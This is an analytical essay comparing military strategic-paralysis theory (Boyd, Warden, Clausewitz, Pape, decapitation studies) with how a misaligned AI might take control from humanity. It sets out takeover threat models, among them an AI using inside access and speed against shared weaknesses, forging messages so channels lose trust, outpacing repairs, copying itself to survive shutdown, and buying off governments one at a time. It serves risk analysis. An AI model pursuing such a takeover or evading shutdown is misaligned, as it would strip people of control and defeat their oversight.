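# Strategic paralysis as a model of AI takeover: where it fits and where it fails

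## What strategic paralysis is and why it is compared with AI takeover

Strategic paralysis is the military idea of defeating an opponent by disabling its ability to decide, communicate and act together, while leaving most of its forces and people alive. The idea has ancient roots, but its modern form comes mainly from two American air force colonels, John Boyd and John Warden, and it became famous during the 1991 war against Iraq. Some researchers worry that artificial intelligence (AI) systems with the wrong goals could one day take control from humans. Strategic paralysis may be relevant here because such systems might get further by disabling human institutions than by fighting them.

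### Disabling an opponent without destroying it

In *John Boyd and John Warden* (1995), David Fadok drew his working definition of paralysis from earlier writers. He adopted the British theorist J. F. C. Fuller's view that war has a physical, a mental and a moral side. The attacker disables the opponent's physical strength and disorients its thinking, and its will to resist then collapses. The intent is nonlethal, though people may still die. The attacker keeps destruction as small as the purpose permits and seeks the largest political effect for the least military effort.

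The German historian Hans Delbrück divided strategy into annihilation, which destroys the enemy's armed forces in decisive battle, and attrition, which exhausts them by alternating battle and maneuver over a long period. Fadok placed paralysis outside both. Like annihilation, it is meant to be quick, but the attacker goes around the armed forces and strikes whatever supplies and directs them. Fuller likened this to killing a man with a shot through the head, rather than letting him bleed slowly from many small wounds. But Jason Barlow, another Air Force officer whom Fadok cites, thought paralysis differed from annihilation in the available technology, not in intent.

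Coercion is harder to distinguish from paralysis. In Warden's scheme, a coercive strategy makes the losses from further resistance too great, so the enemy's leaders choose to give in. Paralysis makes resistance impossible, so the attacker can change the enemy's policy without their cooperation. A coerced government still functions and signs a surrender, which paralysis makes unnecessary. Fadok's definition blurs this distinction because it ends with a collapse of will. Warden's stricter version is more relevant to AI, since a takeover would not require anyone to surrender.

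In this literature, an opponent's center of gravity is the part on which its ability or will to resist most depends. Decapitation means killing, capturing or cutting off an opponent's leaders to disable what they lead. Planners can also try to cause paralysis by attacking electricity, transport, or the links that let separate groups cooperate.

### Boyd's loop and Warden's rings

Boyd's version of strategic paralysis targets the opponent's mind. Boyd had flown the F-86 fighter in the Korean War, where American pilots shot down about ten Soviet-built MiG-15s for each aircraft they lost. The MiG was the better machine in many respects, but the F-86 could switch faster from one maneuver to the next. Boyd turned this into a general theory, in which every person or organization repeatedly observes, orients itself, decides and acts (the "OODA loop"). Orientation, which means forming a picture of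 what is going on, matters most because the other steps depend on it. A side that gets through the loop faster changes the situation before its opponent's response arrives, so the response no longer fits. Similarly, a careful reply in a fast group chat can arrive after the conversation has moved on and add to the confusion. Boyd thought that in war the opponent's picture would drift further and further from reality until confusion became panic. An attacker can speed up its own loop by letting subordinates act freely toward a shared aim, and slow the opponent's with varied and ambiguous threats. Slightly East of New (2010) reproduces a slide in which Boyd says that a faster tempo itself makes the attacker look unpredictable.

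Warden's version works on physical structure. He described any opponent as five concentric rings, with leadership at the center, followed by "organic essentials" such as energy, then infrastructure, population and, on the outside, the armed forces. Each ring has its own centers of gravity, which a planner finds by dividing the ring into five smaller ones, as often as necessary. The attacker then hits the chosen points nearly all at once, so the opponent has no time for repairs. A busy restaurant kitchen shows why leadership comes first. If the head chef who calls the orders disappears, the cooks, ovens and food are still there, but the dishes for one table no longer come out together. Sources disagree about how strict the ranking is. According to a US Air Force reading guide to *Airpower Reborn*, a collection edited by John Andreas Olsen, many readers mistake the rings for a list of targets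 in order of value, when Warden wanted planners to start from the outcome they wanted and work backward. Fadok, who interviewed Warden, presents the rings in descending order of importance and finds an unwavering emphasis on leadership.

Fadok concluded that Boyd and Warden both aimed at the enemy's command, and that their theories complement each other because Boyd attacked the process by which it works and Warden attacked its form. He also found a weakness in each theory, and both weaknesses carry over to AI. Boyd assumed that tempo matters to the opponent, but a slow basketball team can refuse to play at a fast team's pace, and Mao Zedong's strategy against Japan was to survive and draw the war out. Similarly, an AI that acts faster than people gains less if people can safely wait, or can switch things off and sort out the confusion later. Warden treated the enemy as something that does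 not react. He argued that simultaneous precision strikes would leave it no opportunity to react, but Fadok found it hard to imagine a real war like that.

The 1991 Gulf War made strategic paralysis popular because planners used it openly and won quickly. *On Target* (Davis, 2002), an official Air Force history, describes a plan founded on Warden's theories, with a strategic phase meant to isolate and incapacitate Saddam Hussein's government. According to the Mitchell Institute (2021), the air campaign opened with nearly a thousand aircraft on the first day and ran for about six weeks, and ground forces joined only for the last four days. In the introduction to Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), Grant Hammond recalls that commanders and news anchors explained the victory with Boyd's phrase "getting inside the enemy's decision cycle".

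### Misaligned AI, takeover and disempowerment

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over the world's important decisions against human wishes. Disempowerment is the resulting loss of people's ability to shape their collective future, whether or not they survive.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales (2024) sets out the usual argument for taking AI takeover seriously, then questions some of its steps. The argument starts from the claim that developers have reason to build AI systems that choose actions to promote a goal. Money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal, so many such systems would have reason to acquire them. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that the systems' goals include respect for human welfare. People also already use AI in economic and military systems, which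 gives it a starting position. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Leonard Dung goes further and argues that disempowering humanity would itself be useful for a large range of misaligned goals.

Bales thinks this last step needs more support than it usually gets, because "power" has two meanings. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do. Power to do things is the ability to carry out a wide range of actions. If one party holds illegitimate power over another, the other is disempowered by definition. But one party can gain power to do things without disempowering anyone. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence, and the patients gain too. The argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power to do things, so it needs a further premise to show that humans would lose power, for instance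 that the AI takes resources people need or acts to stop people from interfering.

Strategic paralysis is one candidate for that connection because it is a way to stop interference. An AI does not have to command the people who would oppose its plans if they cannot organize their opposition.

Bales distinguishes three kinds of human loss: domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where people can no longer build decent everyday lives; and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilization. Fadok uses "incapacitation" differently, to mean paralysis itself. A successful paralysis of human institutions would primarily be disenfranchisement in Bales's sense. People might still eat, work and raise children, but nobody could organize a decision to take back control.

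Humans could also lose their influence without a takeover. In a passage quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that this could happen step by step as machines outcompete humans, without any coordinated power-seeking. Strategic paralysis doesn't apply to that scenario, because nobody is attacking.

### Why an AI might disable people and not kill them

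Bales argues that an AI might want power over humans so that it could use their labor and prevent them from shutting it down or building a rival. These reasons hold only within a certain range of ability, which Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". A weak system cannot overpower anyone, while a very strong one does the work better itself and has little to fear. A system in between can defeat human institutions but still needs people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines. Killing those people would destroy what it depends on, so it would do better to disable their capacity to resist.

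The motive is therefore temporary at best, and Bales is unsure that the zone exists. Any system able to seize power over humanity might already be able to do without people. Beyond the zone, a system with modest goals may leave people alone, but one with unbounded goals may try to take every resource, including those that keep people alive, and then the case for nonlethal methods disappears. Bales also doubts that force of any kind is the obvious choice. People would retaliate, with help from the AI systems they still controlled, and an AI might get the same labor more safely by paying for it.

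An AI's dependence on human labor also complicates the comparison. Chips and electricity come from long chains of firms, banks, ports and regulators, all of which need to communicate and make decisions. An attacker who disrupts those functions to stop political resistance also stops the deliveries. Warden's planners could treat Iraq's electricity supply as a target, but an AI that still depended on the human economy would have to disable collective resistance while keeping production running. That is a much more selective operation than anything in the five rings.

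### The comparison laid out

Bales cites none of the air-power theorists, and Boyd and Warden wrote about wars between people. The argument linking the two literatures is an analogy with four parts.

| | Paralysis in air war | Paralysis in an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A state or coalition with an air force | One or more misaligned AI systems, perhaps cooperating |
| Target | The enemy's government and military command | The institutions through which people decide and act together, including those able to shut AI systems down |
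| Means | Simultaneous strikes, cut communications, deception, tempo | Misuse of software, accounts and machines, cut communications, deception, tempo |
| Winning | The enemy cannot prevent a particular political outcome | People cannot regain control, now or later |

The comparison is weakest in the last row. In 1991 the coalition wanted Iraq out of Kuwait, and six weeks of Iraqi incapacity were enough to achieve that. The coalition did not need to govern Iraq, where Saddam Hussein stayed in power. An AI takeover would have to turn temporary incapacity into lasting control, and we can learn little about that from the most famous example of paralysis.

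An AI supposedly has three advantages over an air force. First, it would have inside access, meaning permissions it already holds within the systems it attacks, whereas Warden's planners needed stealth aircraft to reach Baghdad. Second, it would act at machine speed, which is an extreme form of Boyd's advantage. Third, it would attack without a declared war. Fadok suspected that paralysis might come to depend on striking first, and noted how much Americans dislike the idea after Pearl Harbor. An AI might not share that dislike, and its victims might not realize at first that they were under attack.

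Two things supposedly count against it. The first is that humanity has no single center of gravity. Warden meant the rings to apply to any organization that directs and sustains itself, including guerrilla bands as well as industrial states, but humanity has no common leadership to place at the center of the rings. Fadok expected the leadership ring to lose importance even within states as networks replaced hierarchies, and he accepted that some opponents might be redundant enough to have no vulnerable center. The second is paralysis's poor record after 1991, which has led one critic in War on the Rocks to call Warden's framework a handicap for later air strategy.

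The comparison between strategic paralysis and AI takeover depends on whether both would work through the same causes. A dolphin looks like a shark, but only the shark would suffocate if the water lost its oxygen. Speed and surprise are likewise surface features. Paralysis works when the parts of the opponent depend on something that the attacker has disabled and that they cannot replace in time. If hospitals, armies and power companies can carry on and find new ways to cooperate after their usual leaders and channels fail, an AI attack could look exactly like Warden's diagrams and still not paralyze anyone. If they cannot, the comparison could hold even if the attack used no bombs. Six conditions must hold for an attack to cause paralysis in this way: the attacker must know the key nodes (the people, organizations and facilities through which many others work), reach them, disable enough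 of them at once, act faster than repairs can be made, stop joint action, and consolidate its control.

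## The conditions paralysis needs, and whether humanity meets them

To derive the six conditions, start with people who have lost control for good and work backward. The attacker must have consolidated. That takes time, so for a while its opponents could not act together. They could not act together because the nodes they relied on had failed and stayed down, and the attacker could only have managed that if it had found those nodes and reached them. In the order in which an attacker would face them, the conditions are:

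1. It knows which nodes matter. An attacker that guesses wrong may disable impressive offices while the real work goes on elsewhere.
2. It can reach them. Knowing that a decision depends on three people in a room is no use to an attacker that has no way of getting to them.
3. It disables enough of them at once. If nodes fail one at a time, the remaining ones take over the work and everyone gets a warning.
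4. It keeps them down faster than people can repair or replace them.
5. The losses stop joint action. A country with dead phones and empty ministries is in a bad way, but it is not paralyzed if people still agree on a response and carry it out.
6. It consolidates before people recover, so that they cannot take control back once the phones work again.

No air-power theorist lists all six conditions, but Boyd and Warden assumed several of them. Fadok noted that attacks on command assume the enemy depends on an identifiable and vulnerable system of governance, which covers knowing the nodes and reaching them. Warden's nearly simultaneous strikes were meant to disable enough at once and leave no time for repairs. The theorists said less about whether people would find substitutes for what they lost, though Barlow described a nation's key elements as self-compensating as well as interdependent.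 They hardly discussed consolidation, since an air force can leave after winning a limited war.

Strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another. An attacker that doesn't know which ten of a hundred nodes matter can attack all hundred, if it can disable that many at once. A single cause, such as very broad access, could also satisfy several conditions. So it would be a mistake to give each condition a probability and multiply the six probabilities, though an attacker that completely lacks any one condition will fail.

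### Where inside access and speed help

A misaligned AI's inside access and speed would not help equally with every condition.

| Condition | Inside access | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the key nodes | Helps a lot, because messages and files show who relies on whom | Helps with sorting through the records |
| Reaching them | Helps a lot | Hardly helps |
| Disabling enough at once | Helps if the same access covers many nodes | Helps a lot |
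| Outpacing repair | Helps until people take the access away | Helps against software repairs, hardly against physical ones |
| Stopping joint action | Helps only with channels the AI can get into | Helps little if people have agreed beforehand what to do |
| Consolidating | Hardly helps by itself | Hardly helps |

The strategist Eliot Cohen, whom Fadok cites, complained that planning of Warden's kind treats the enemy as "a passive collection of targets" and discourages planners from studying its language, politics and culture. An AI that has read much of what people have written should know more about these subjects than such planners did. But records mostly show how an organization works on ordinary days. They contain much less about who would step in during an emergency, often because nobody has decided. When a flood closes a school, for example, a parent with no official role may end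 up organizing the response.

Inside access also becomes less useful once an attacker has used it, because defenders may then block it. It is therefore most valuable in the opening attack and progressively less valuable in the struggle over repairs, unless the attacker can hide how it got in.

Speed matters most when both sides are working in software. It gives an attacker no advantage over people who can act without waiting for a message. Hospital staff who already know to switch to paper when their screens go dark, for example, have made their decision before the attack begins. Consolidation is slow because the attacker has to build or seize machines, find people to run them, and get everyone else used to the new arrangement. Faster thinking shortens only some of that work, and people facing an AI would have the same reason as Mao to prolong the conflict. The two advantages therefore make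 a strong opening attack more plausible, but they do little to help the attacker stop joint action or consolidate control.

### Disabling enough nodes at once

No study provides realistic numbers for an attack of this kind, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose an attacker must disable 20 nodes, and each attempt has an independent 95% chance of success. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 50 nodes, it falls to about 8%. To have a 90% chance of disabling all 50, the attacker would need each attempt to succeed 99.8% of the time.

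Most of this protection disappears if the nodes share a weakness, because then many can fail together. Engineers call this common-cause failure. If all 50 nodes use the same product, and the attacker has a method that works against it 95% of the time, then all 50 fail 95% of the time. Real cases probably lie in between. If the 50 nodes depend on five unrelated suppliers, and a successful attack on a supplier takes down all its customers, an attacker who succeeds against each supplier 95% of the time has a 77% chance of taking down all 50. Protection depends on the number of independent causes of failure, which may be far smaller than the number of institutions. There are nearly two hundred governments, but many of them may buy the same few products, and reliance on shared AI systems could reduce the number of independent causes further.

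A shared weakness helps an unreliable attacker even more. If each attempt works one time in ten, the chance of disabling all 20 nodes is one in ten when they share a weakness, but one in a hundred billion billion when they are independent.

The calculation also allows only one try at each node. With two independent tries, the chance of disabling each node rises to 99.75%, and the chance of disabling all 50 rises from 8% to 88%. The attacker can try again after a failure nobody notices, but a failure that sets off an alarm may end the whole plan, so good detection can protect people even when it doesn't directly stop an attack.

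The most important assumption is that every node has to fail. If 45 of the 50 failing is enough, the attacker's chance of success is 96%. The number required depends on the function being attacked. One surviving person may be able to raise an alarm, but a supply chain can stop when a few of its links fail. This is a problem for an AI that still needs human labor, because it has to stop the alarms without stopping the supply chains.

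The same arithmetic can also work against humans. If they had to shut down a misaligned AI at 50 independent sites, and each shutdown had a 95% chance of working, they would have only an 8% chance of shutting down all 50. Redundancy helps whichever side needs only one survivor, and that may be the AI if it can copy itself.

### Outpacing repair

An attacker that has disabled enough nodes must then keep them down. A simple balance, again with illustrative numbers, shows how hard that is. Let d be the failure rate, the share of working nodes that the attacker disables each day, and let r be the repair rate, the share of disabled nodes that people restore each day. If a share D of all nodes is down, then d × (1 − D) of them fail each day and r × D come back. These flows cancel out when

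D = d / (d + r)

and the share of nodes down drifts toward that level wherever it starts.

If a node works for 10 days on average before the attacker disables it, d is 0.1. If people repair it in 2 days on average, r is 0.5, and about 17% of nodes are down at any time. If repairs take 40 days, r is 0.025 and 80% are down. The attacker disables working nodes at the same rate in both cases, so the whole difference comes from repair speed. To keep 90% of nodes down against two-day repairs, the attacker would have to disable each one again about five hours after it came back.

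A perfect first strike gives the attacker time but doesn't change this balance. Suppose every node fails at once and the attacks then stop. With two-day repairs, half the nodes are back within a day and a half. With 40-day repairs, that takes four weeks, which might be long enough for the attacker to consolidate some gains.

The formula treats repairs as independent of the damage, which is probably its worst simplification. Repair crews need phones, fuel, wages and someone to tell them where to go. If the repair rate instead shrinks in proportion to the share of nodes still working, the share down settles at d / r when d is smaller than r. Two-day repairs then leave 20% of nodes down, hardly different from before. But if d is larger than r, the damage keeps slowing repairs until everything is down, so 40-day repairs leave 100% of nodes down instead of 80%. Paralysis is therefore most plausible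 for functions that take a long time to restore and that other repairs depend on.

The rates also change during an attack, usually in the defenders' favor if they get through the first days. Defenders close the route the attacker used, so d falls, and they get faster with practice, so r rises. Leadership can be restored very quickly if everyone knows who the deputies are and the deputies already have the authority to act. This is the reasoning behind dispersed command of the kind Iran adopted.

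Warden's formula for combat effectiveness does not avoid the repair problem. He multiplied physical strength by moral strength, so if physical strength is zero, it doesn't matter how determined people are. Fadok replied that reducing physical strength to zero amounts to annihilation, which Warden himself considered rare and difficult. An attacker that wants only to paralyze also leaves people alive, and often still determined, so they become effective again once they have working equipment.

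### Whether humanity has a center of gravity

Humanity has no single center of gravity, which is another reason to doubt that anyone could paralyze it. The concept comes from the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz. American military manuals described a center of gravity as a source of strength, but the historian Antulio Echevarria, working from the German text in *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity*, argues that Clausewitz meant a focal point that holds the enemy's forces together and gives them direction.

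Echevarria's best example is from 1814, when Napoleon faced a Prussian army under Blücher and a larger Austrian one under Schwarzenberg. Napoleon beat Blücher, then turned away to drive back the Austrians, and finished off neither. Clausewitz thought he should have kept attacking Blücher, whose army was smaller but whose initiative drew the others along. If the Prussians had collapsed, the Austrians would have withdrawn too.

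Strategic paralysis only works against an enemy connected enough to act as one. Clausewitz argues in *Plan of War when the Destruction of the Enemy is the Object*, a chapter of *On War* (Bibliomania), that this connection weakens with political and physical distance. One state's army in a single theater of war is a unity. Separate allied armies in the same theater depend on each other enough that a blow against one can topple the other. If they attack a state from opposite sides, almost no connection remains. Echevarria (2012), in *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity Legacy*, turned this into a test for planners, who should look for a center of gravity only if a telling blow against one part of the enemy would have the same effect on the rest. The search is unlikely to be worthwhile if the enemy is too fragmented or decentralized. Echevarria's earlier article used al-Qaeda as an example, since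 success against it in Afghanistan might not cause its cells in Europe or Singapore to collapse.

Humanity meets these conditions poorly. Clausewitz placed the center of gravity of a faction-ridden state in its capital, and that of a small state with a powerful protector in the protector's army. Humanity has no capital to take and no protector. He placed an alliance's center in its members' common interests, and that of a popular uprising in its main leaders and public opinion. People resisting an AI would be closer to these last two cases, resembling a loose alliance or a very large uprising. An AI could offer some of them separate deals, or try to persuade the public that resistance was pointless. A single government could also end up in Blücher's position. If it led the effort to contain AI and others took part only because it did, its defeat might end the whole effort.

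Physical distance matters much less to an attack through computer networks than it did to Clausewitz's armies. Echevarria (2003), in *Globalization and the Nature of War*, warned that a cyberattack on one sector in one country could harm other sectors and neighboring countries, and that the effects might spread around the world. On this view, humanity is becoming more connected in the sense that damage can spread between countries, but the test for a center of gravity is whether the rest would stop resisting. A failure in one country could raise prices everywhere and still leave every other government able to make decisions. It would threaten joint action only if those governments needed the failed system to decide or communicate.

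The center of gravity concept fits an AI takeover in one respect. Echevarria points out that Clausewitz applied it only to wars fought for the enemy's complete defeat, and a takeover would aim at something much closer to that than the limited war against Iraq in 1991 did. Echevarria thinks the Americans should not have used the concept at all in that war. Their commanders could not agree on Iraq's centers of gravity. The regional commander saw three, while the air commander had twelve sets of targets and treated each as a center.

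Still, humanity's lack of a center of gravity is not strong evidence that it is safe. Echevarria complains that nobody has systematically tested Clausewitz's theory, and quotes officers who say that planning teams can argue about a center of gravity for days before the strongest personality wins. More importantly, he allows that success may depend on a "set of keys" rather than one. Without a center, humanity could not be defeated by a single blow, but it might still be defeated by many at once, depending on whether the targets fail independently.

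### Disunity and sideways channels

A target without a center may also be unable to organize a joint defense. Clausewitz observed in *On War* that no state takes another's cause as seriously as its own. Allies promised a small, fixed number of troops, usually under a commander who answered to his own government, and acted as if those troops were all they could lose. The Spanish conquerors of the Americas benefited from even deeper divisions, since local enemies of the ruling powers fought on their side.

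Clausewitz also gave an exception, when extreme danger drove the states of Europe to fight Napoleon in earnest. An obvious AI attack might have the same effect, but those states knew who was attacking them. If attributing an AI attack takes weeks, each government may treat the early failures as its own local problem or blame a rival.

Whether disunity hurts or helps the defenders depends on what the defense requires. If every major government must agree to shut down a system, disunity may be fatal. If any one of several governments could shut it down alone, disunity helps the defenders, because the attacker must stop each government separately.

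Fadok went further and thought that decentralized opponents would be vulnerable to their own kind of paralysis. He took the idea from Boyd. Clausewitz looked for one hub and expected the damage to spread outward from it, but Boyd thought that an enemy has many hubs, which draw their strength more from cooperating with each other than from anything inside them. Boyd therefore advised attackers to break the connections between the hubs and leave the hubs themselves alone, creating what he called "non-cooperative centers of gravity".

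In 1995, Fadok expected this to become the main form of paralysis as networks replaced hierarchies, a trend he took from John Naisbitt's 1982 bestseller *Megatrends*. Cooperation between semi-independent units would then matter more than orders from above, so attackers would target the channels between units instead of those between commanders and subordinates. The units could not manage alone, because no single part of such an organization has all the information needed to solve the problem, according to a description by George Orr that Fadok quotes.

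For humanity, this version is more worrying than decapitation because it works even against a target with no single leader or capital city. To contain a misaligned AI, governments, companies and scientists would have to cooperate across borders, and nobody could order them all to do it. The AI might not have to cut their communications, because if people could no longer tell real messages from forged ones, they would stop trusting channels that still worked.

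The number of separate channels matters as much as the number of nodes. Twenty groups form 190 pairs. If each pair had an independent link, and an attacker had a 95% chance of cutting each one, it would have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of cutting them all. If all the links ran through one network, it would need to cut only that network. Decentralized organizations can come to depend on a single network without noticing. Fadok presents a design by Gary Vincent that gives small military units wide freedom to act, but the units all get their information about the battle from a single data net.

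Vincent's units also share a doctrine and a goal, and they would keep those if the net failed. People who have agreed in advance what each of them will do can cooperate for a while without communicating, as families do when they choose a meeting place before entering a crowd. This works best for simple responses, such as disconnecting certain systems at an agreed sign of trouble, and badly when the situation is new and people have to compare what they know, as they probably would in an AI attack. Fadok based his forecast on theory and trends in business, and he gave no example of a war in which cutting sideways channels had paralyzed a decentralized enemy. The mechanism is plausible, but we can't work out from the theory how many channels an attacker would have to break.

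### Winning without a surrender

Nobody can surrender on humanity's behalf, which may be a problem for an attacker. Clausewitz argues that destroying the enemy's army and occupying its country does not end a war, because fighting can break out again even under full occupation. The government and its allies must also sign a peace, or the people must submit. A peace may not last either, but it weakens resistance, because there are always many people who would prefer peace and who stop resisting once it is signed.

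A signed surrender helps the winner because soldiers then have orders to stop fighting and officials have permission to cooperate. An AI could not get this from all of humanity at once, because a head of state can surrender only one state. Even within that state, a surrender might not end the resistance. Fadok criticized Warden's focus on leaders because the population or the armed forces may decide differently from the leadership.

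Paralysis can make this problem worse for the attacker. Echevarria warns that an enemy may strike back after a fatal blow, like a dead spider whose legs keep moving. A government that can no longer communicate cannot order its forces to stand down, and some of those forces may have instructions to retaliate if they lose contact. Such retaliation could threaten an AI that depends on fragile equipment or on the people who maintain it.

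But disempowerment does not require a surrender, any more than Warden's version of paralysis did. The small shareholders of a large company can lose control of it without voting to give it up, because nobody can get enough of them together to overrule the managers. Humanity could likewise lose control without agreeing to, if people could not organize a decision to take it back.

Without a surrender, that state of affairs takes continual effort to maintain, because people go on repairing and the attacker has to go on disabling. If people surrendered, they would stop trying, r in the repair formula would fall to zero, and even a slow attacker would eventually disable everything. The attacker could also end the effort by growing so strong that a human recovery no longer threatened it, or by making people so dependent on its services that they stopped trying to do without them. Such dependence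 would come close to what Clausewitz meant by a people's submission, even if nobody formally surrendered.

An AI might also get its opponents to surrender one at a time. Clausewitz noticed that when an ally's small contingent fails, the ally tries to leave the war while giving up as little as it can. Governments and companies that had lost touch with each other might do the same. Each would compare the AI's offer with resisting alone, and each one that accepted would leave the others with worse prospects.

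## What studies of many campaigns found

How often anyone achieves paralysis is a separate question from what it requires. States have bombed each other to force concessions since 1917 and have killed or captured hundreds of militant leaders, so researchers can count the results. Their studies mostly record whether the target gave in or fell apart. They don't measure all six conditions, so we have to work out from individual cases why a target did or didn't.

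### Pape's count of air campaigns

The best-known count is in Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996). Pape, a political scientist, wanted to know when bombing makes a government give up something important while it can still fight. He assumed that its leaders judge the value of resisting, R, roughly like this:

R = B × p(B) − C × p(C)

B is what they would keep or gain by holding out, and p(B) is their chance of getting it. C is what they would suffer, and p(C) is the chance of suffering it. They concede when R falls below zero. A punishment strategy raises C by hurting civilians. A risk strategy raises p(C) by increasing the damage gradually, so that the enemy expects worse to come. Denial lowers p(B) by wrecking the enemy's military plan. Decapitation, which Pape associated with Warden, has no term of its own. Its supporters expect attacks on leaders and their communications to work partly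 as punishment and partly as denial.

Pape found 33 campaigns between 1917 and 1991 and split some where conditions changed partway through, which gave him 40 cases. For each case, he rated how vulnerable the target's civilians and its military plans were. He counted a case as a success only if the target met the demands before its final defeat. Targets conceded in 14 of the 17 cases where military vulnerability was high, and in 2 of the 23 where it was medium or low, both under nuclear threat. Civilian vulnerability made much less difference, and none once he left out the nuclear cases.

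Pape's theory predicted 37 of the 40 outcomes, according to *Air Power Meets Clausewitz* (Mendes, 2019). That is weaker evidence than it seems, because predicting failure every time would have got 24 right, and Pape knew how each case had ended when he rated it. But *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (Horowitz and Reiter, 2001) reports a similar result, using cases up to 1999 and a statistical model that tested several explanations together. Military vulnerability raised the chance of success, but civilian vulnerability and whether the target was a democracy had no effect. Attackers did worse when they demanded a change of leadership. They succeeded in 19 of 53 cases (36%), according to a passage quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013).

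Neither sample contains much decapitation. In Pape's book, only the 1991 campaign against Iraq made it central. Coalition aircraft attacked about 200 leadership and command facilities, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power even though he was unpopular and Iraq had a long history of coups. So in 1996, the finding that decapitation fails was based on one campaign and an argument.

Pape argued that cutting a country's leaders off from their armies could not paralyze the country for long. National leaders send few orders, and most are short enough for a courier to carry. The orders take days or weeks to execute, so a short delay rarely matters, and commanders in the field usually have authority to act in an emergency. Pape compared national command to a car trip, where a driver who finds one road closed takes another. Moving and supplying an army in battle is more like running a railway, where one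 blocked line holds up everything behind it. He accepted that air attacks can paralyze an army's movement and supply, as they nearly did for German troops in Normandy in 1944.

Vietnam shows the same difference within a single war. From 1965 to 1968, American bombing of supply routes achieved almost nothing, because the guerrillas in the South needed only about 34 tons of supplies a day from the North. In 1972 the North switched to a conventional invasion, which needed far more fuel and ammunition, and a similar air campaign helped stop it.

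Pape's distinction implies that an AI would find it even harder to stop resistance while keeping production running. An order to disconnect a data center is short and people can deliver it in many ways, while feeding a city or making computer chips takes a constant flow of messages and goods. Broad attacks on communications would therefore probably damage production before they stopped resistance.

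### What Pape's critics said

The most important criticism here concerns Pape's rule for success. Pape counted a case as a failure of coercion if the attacker got what it wanted only by defeating the target completely. He therefore counted Germany in 1945 as a failure, although the Allies won. Venable and Lukasik (2021), in *‘Bombing to Win’ at 25*, object that this measures how well bombing coerces, not how much it helps to win. Mendes rejects the distinction and argues that successful coercion is just limited war.

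Pape's rule suits his question but not the study of AI takeover. An attacker that left its opponent alive and defiant but unable to act would have paralyzed it completely, yet Pape would have recorded a failure if nobody conceded. So neither the 36% success rate nor Pape's 16 successes in 40 cases is a base rate for paralysis.

Other critics attacked Pape's categories. A military headquarters is part of both the leadership and the armed forces, so, as Venable and Lukasik point out, the line between decapitation and denial can be unclear. If blinding a headquarters helps an army win, Pape's scheme may attribute to denial a success that Warden would have attributed to paralysis. Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman argued that Pape underrated how strategic bombing reinforces other kinds of pressure. Barry Watts thought the whole approach too orderly for war, where chance matters so much. Warden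 complained that Pape had undervalued decapitation and assumed that wars are mostly about territory.

Pape answered disputes about single cases by arguing that more than ten additional predictions would have to be wrong before his result stopped being statistically significant. That doesn't help if his rule for success is flawed, since the rule applies to every case. He also replied to his critics by adding newer wars. *The True Worth of Air Power* (Pape, 2004) counted six American attempts at decapitation since 1986, all of which failed or backfired: one against Libya, three against Iraq, one against Serbia and one against the Taliban.

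Pape later conceded, in *Hammer and Anvil*, that killing leaders can work against a small group that has little local support and whose members are mainly loyal to particular people. His example is al-Qaeda's core organization in Pakistan, which could not easily replace the people it lost.

The six attempts are weaker evidence than they look. If attacks of this kind worked 30% of the time, six in a row would still fail about 12% of the time. The enemy leader also survived the bombing in all six, so the attempts show little about what happens when a leader is removed. They do show that leaders are hard to find and kill from the air, and that damaging their communications was not enough.

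### What happens when leaders are removed

Three studies of militant groups address that question, and at first sight they contradict each other.

Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) examined 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a group lost a leader. Jordan counted a case as a success if the group was then inactive for two years. Losing a leader did not make groups more likely to collapse. For many large, old, religious or separatist groups, it was associated with a lower chance of collapse.

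In *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), Bryan Price measured how long 207 terrorist groups lasted between 1970 and 2008. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that kept its leader. The effect had halved by the time a group was ten years old, and after about twenty years there may have been none.

In *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), Patrick Johnston compared the successes and failures among 118 attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders. Success raised the chance of the war ending soon by roughly 30 percentage points. Governments also won more often, and insurgents carried out fewer attacks.

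Jordan, Price and Johnston disagree partly because they measured different things. If a group loses its leader and dissolves five years later, Jordan counts the removal as a failure, but in Price's data the same case can still support the finding that removing leaders shortens a group's life. Johnston measured whether the government did better, which can happen while the insurgents still exist.

Governments choose which leaders to attack, and that choice can also skew the results. Killing leaders will look useless if governments concentrate on the most dangerous groups, which are hard to destroy, and more effective than it is if they mostly catch leaders whose groups are already falling apart. Johnston's comparison deals with this best, since whether a raid or bomb finds its target is partly luck. But it leaves out cases in which the government never got close enough to try.

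The studies agree more about which groups survive. Jordan and Price both found that older groups do. In *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (2014), Jordan attributed this to bureaucracy and popular support, because a group with written rules, separate departments and willing recruits can replace a leader and carry on. The US Air Force takes a similar view. In its 2025 doctrine, quoted in Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, it expects attacks on leaders to work best where one charismatic ruler is hard to replace, or where a rigid hierarchy makes leaders and their successors easy to identify.

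Most governments, armies and large companies are old and bureaucratic, so if the pattern extends to them, they should survive the loss of their leaders well. A new emergency body set up to contain an AI might not, because it could depend on a few people who know each other and have no trained deputies, much like a militant group in its first year. The pattern also comes from groups that lost one leader or a few, usually one at a time, so we can't infer from it how a ministry would cope if it lost its leaders, deputies and records on the same day.

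Later research suggests that an organization can lose control of its members without being paralyzed. *Leadership Matters* (2017), by Max Abrahms and Jochen Mierau, found that militant groups directed more of their violence at civilians after successful strikes on their leaders. The groups kept fighting, but with less restraint. *Hit or Miss?* (2009), by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, compared successful and failed assassinations of national leaders. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy when an attempt to assassinate an autocrat succeeded than when it failed. Killing a ruler can evidently change a country's political direction, which is different from paralyzing the country.

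### The record since 1991

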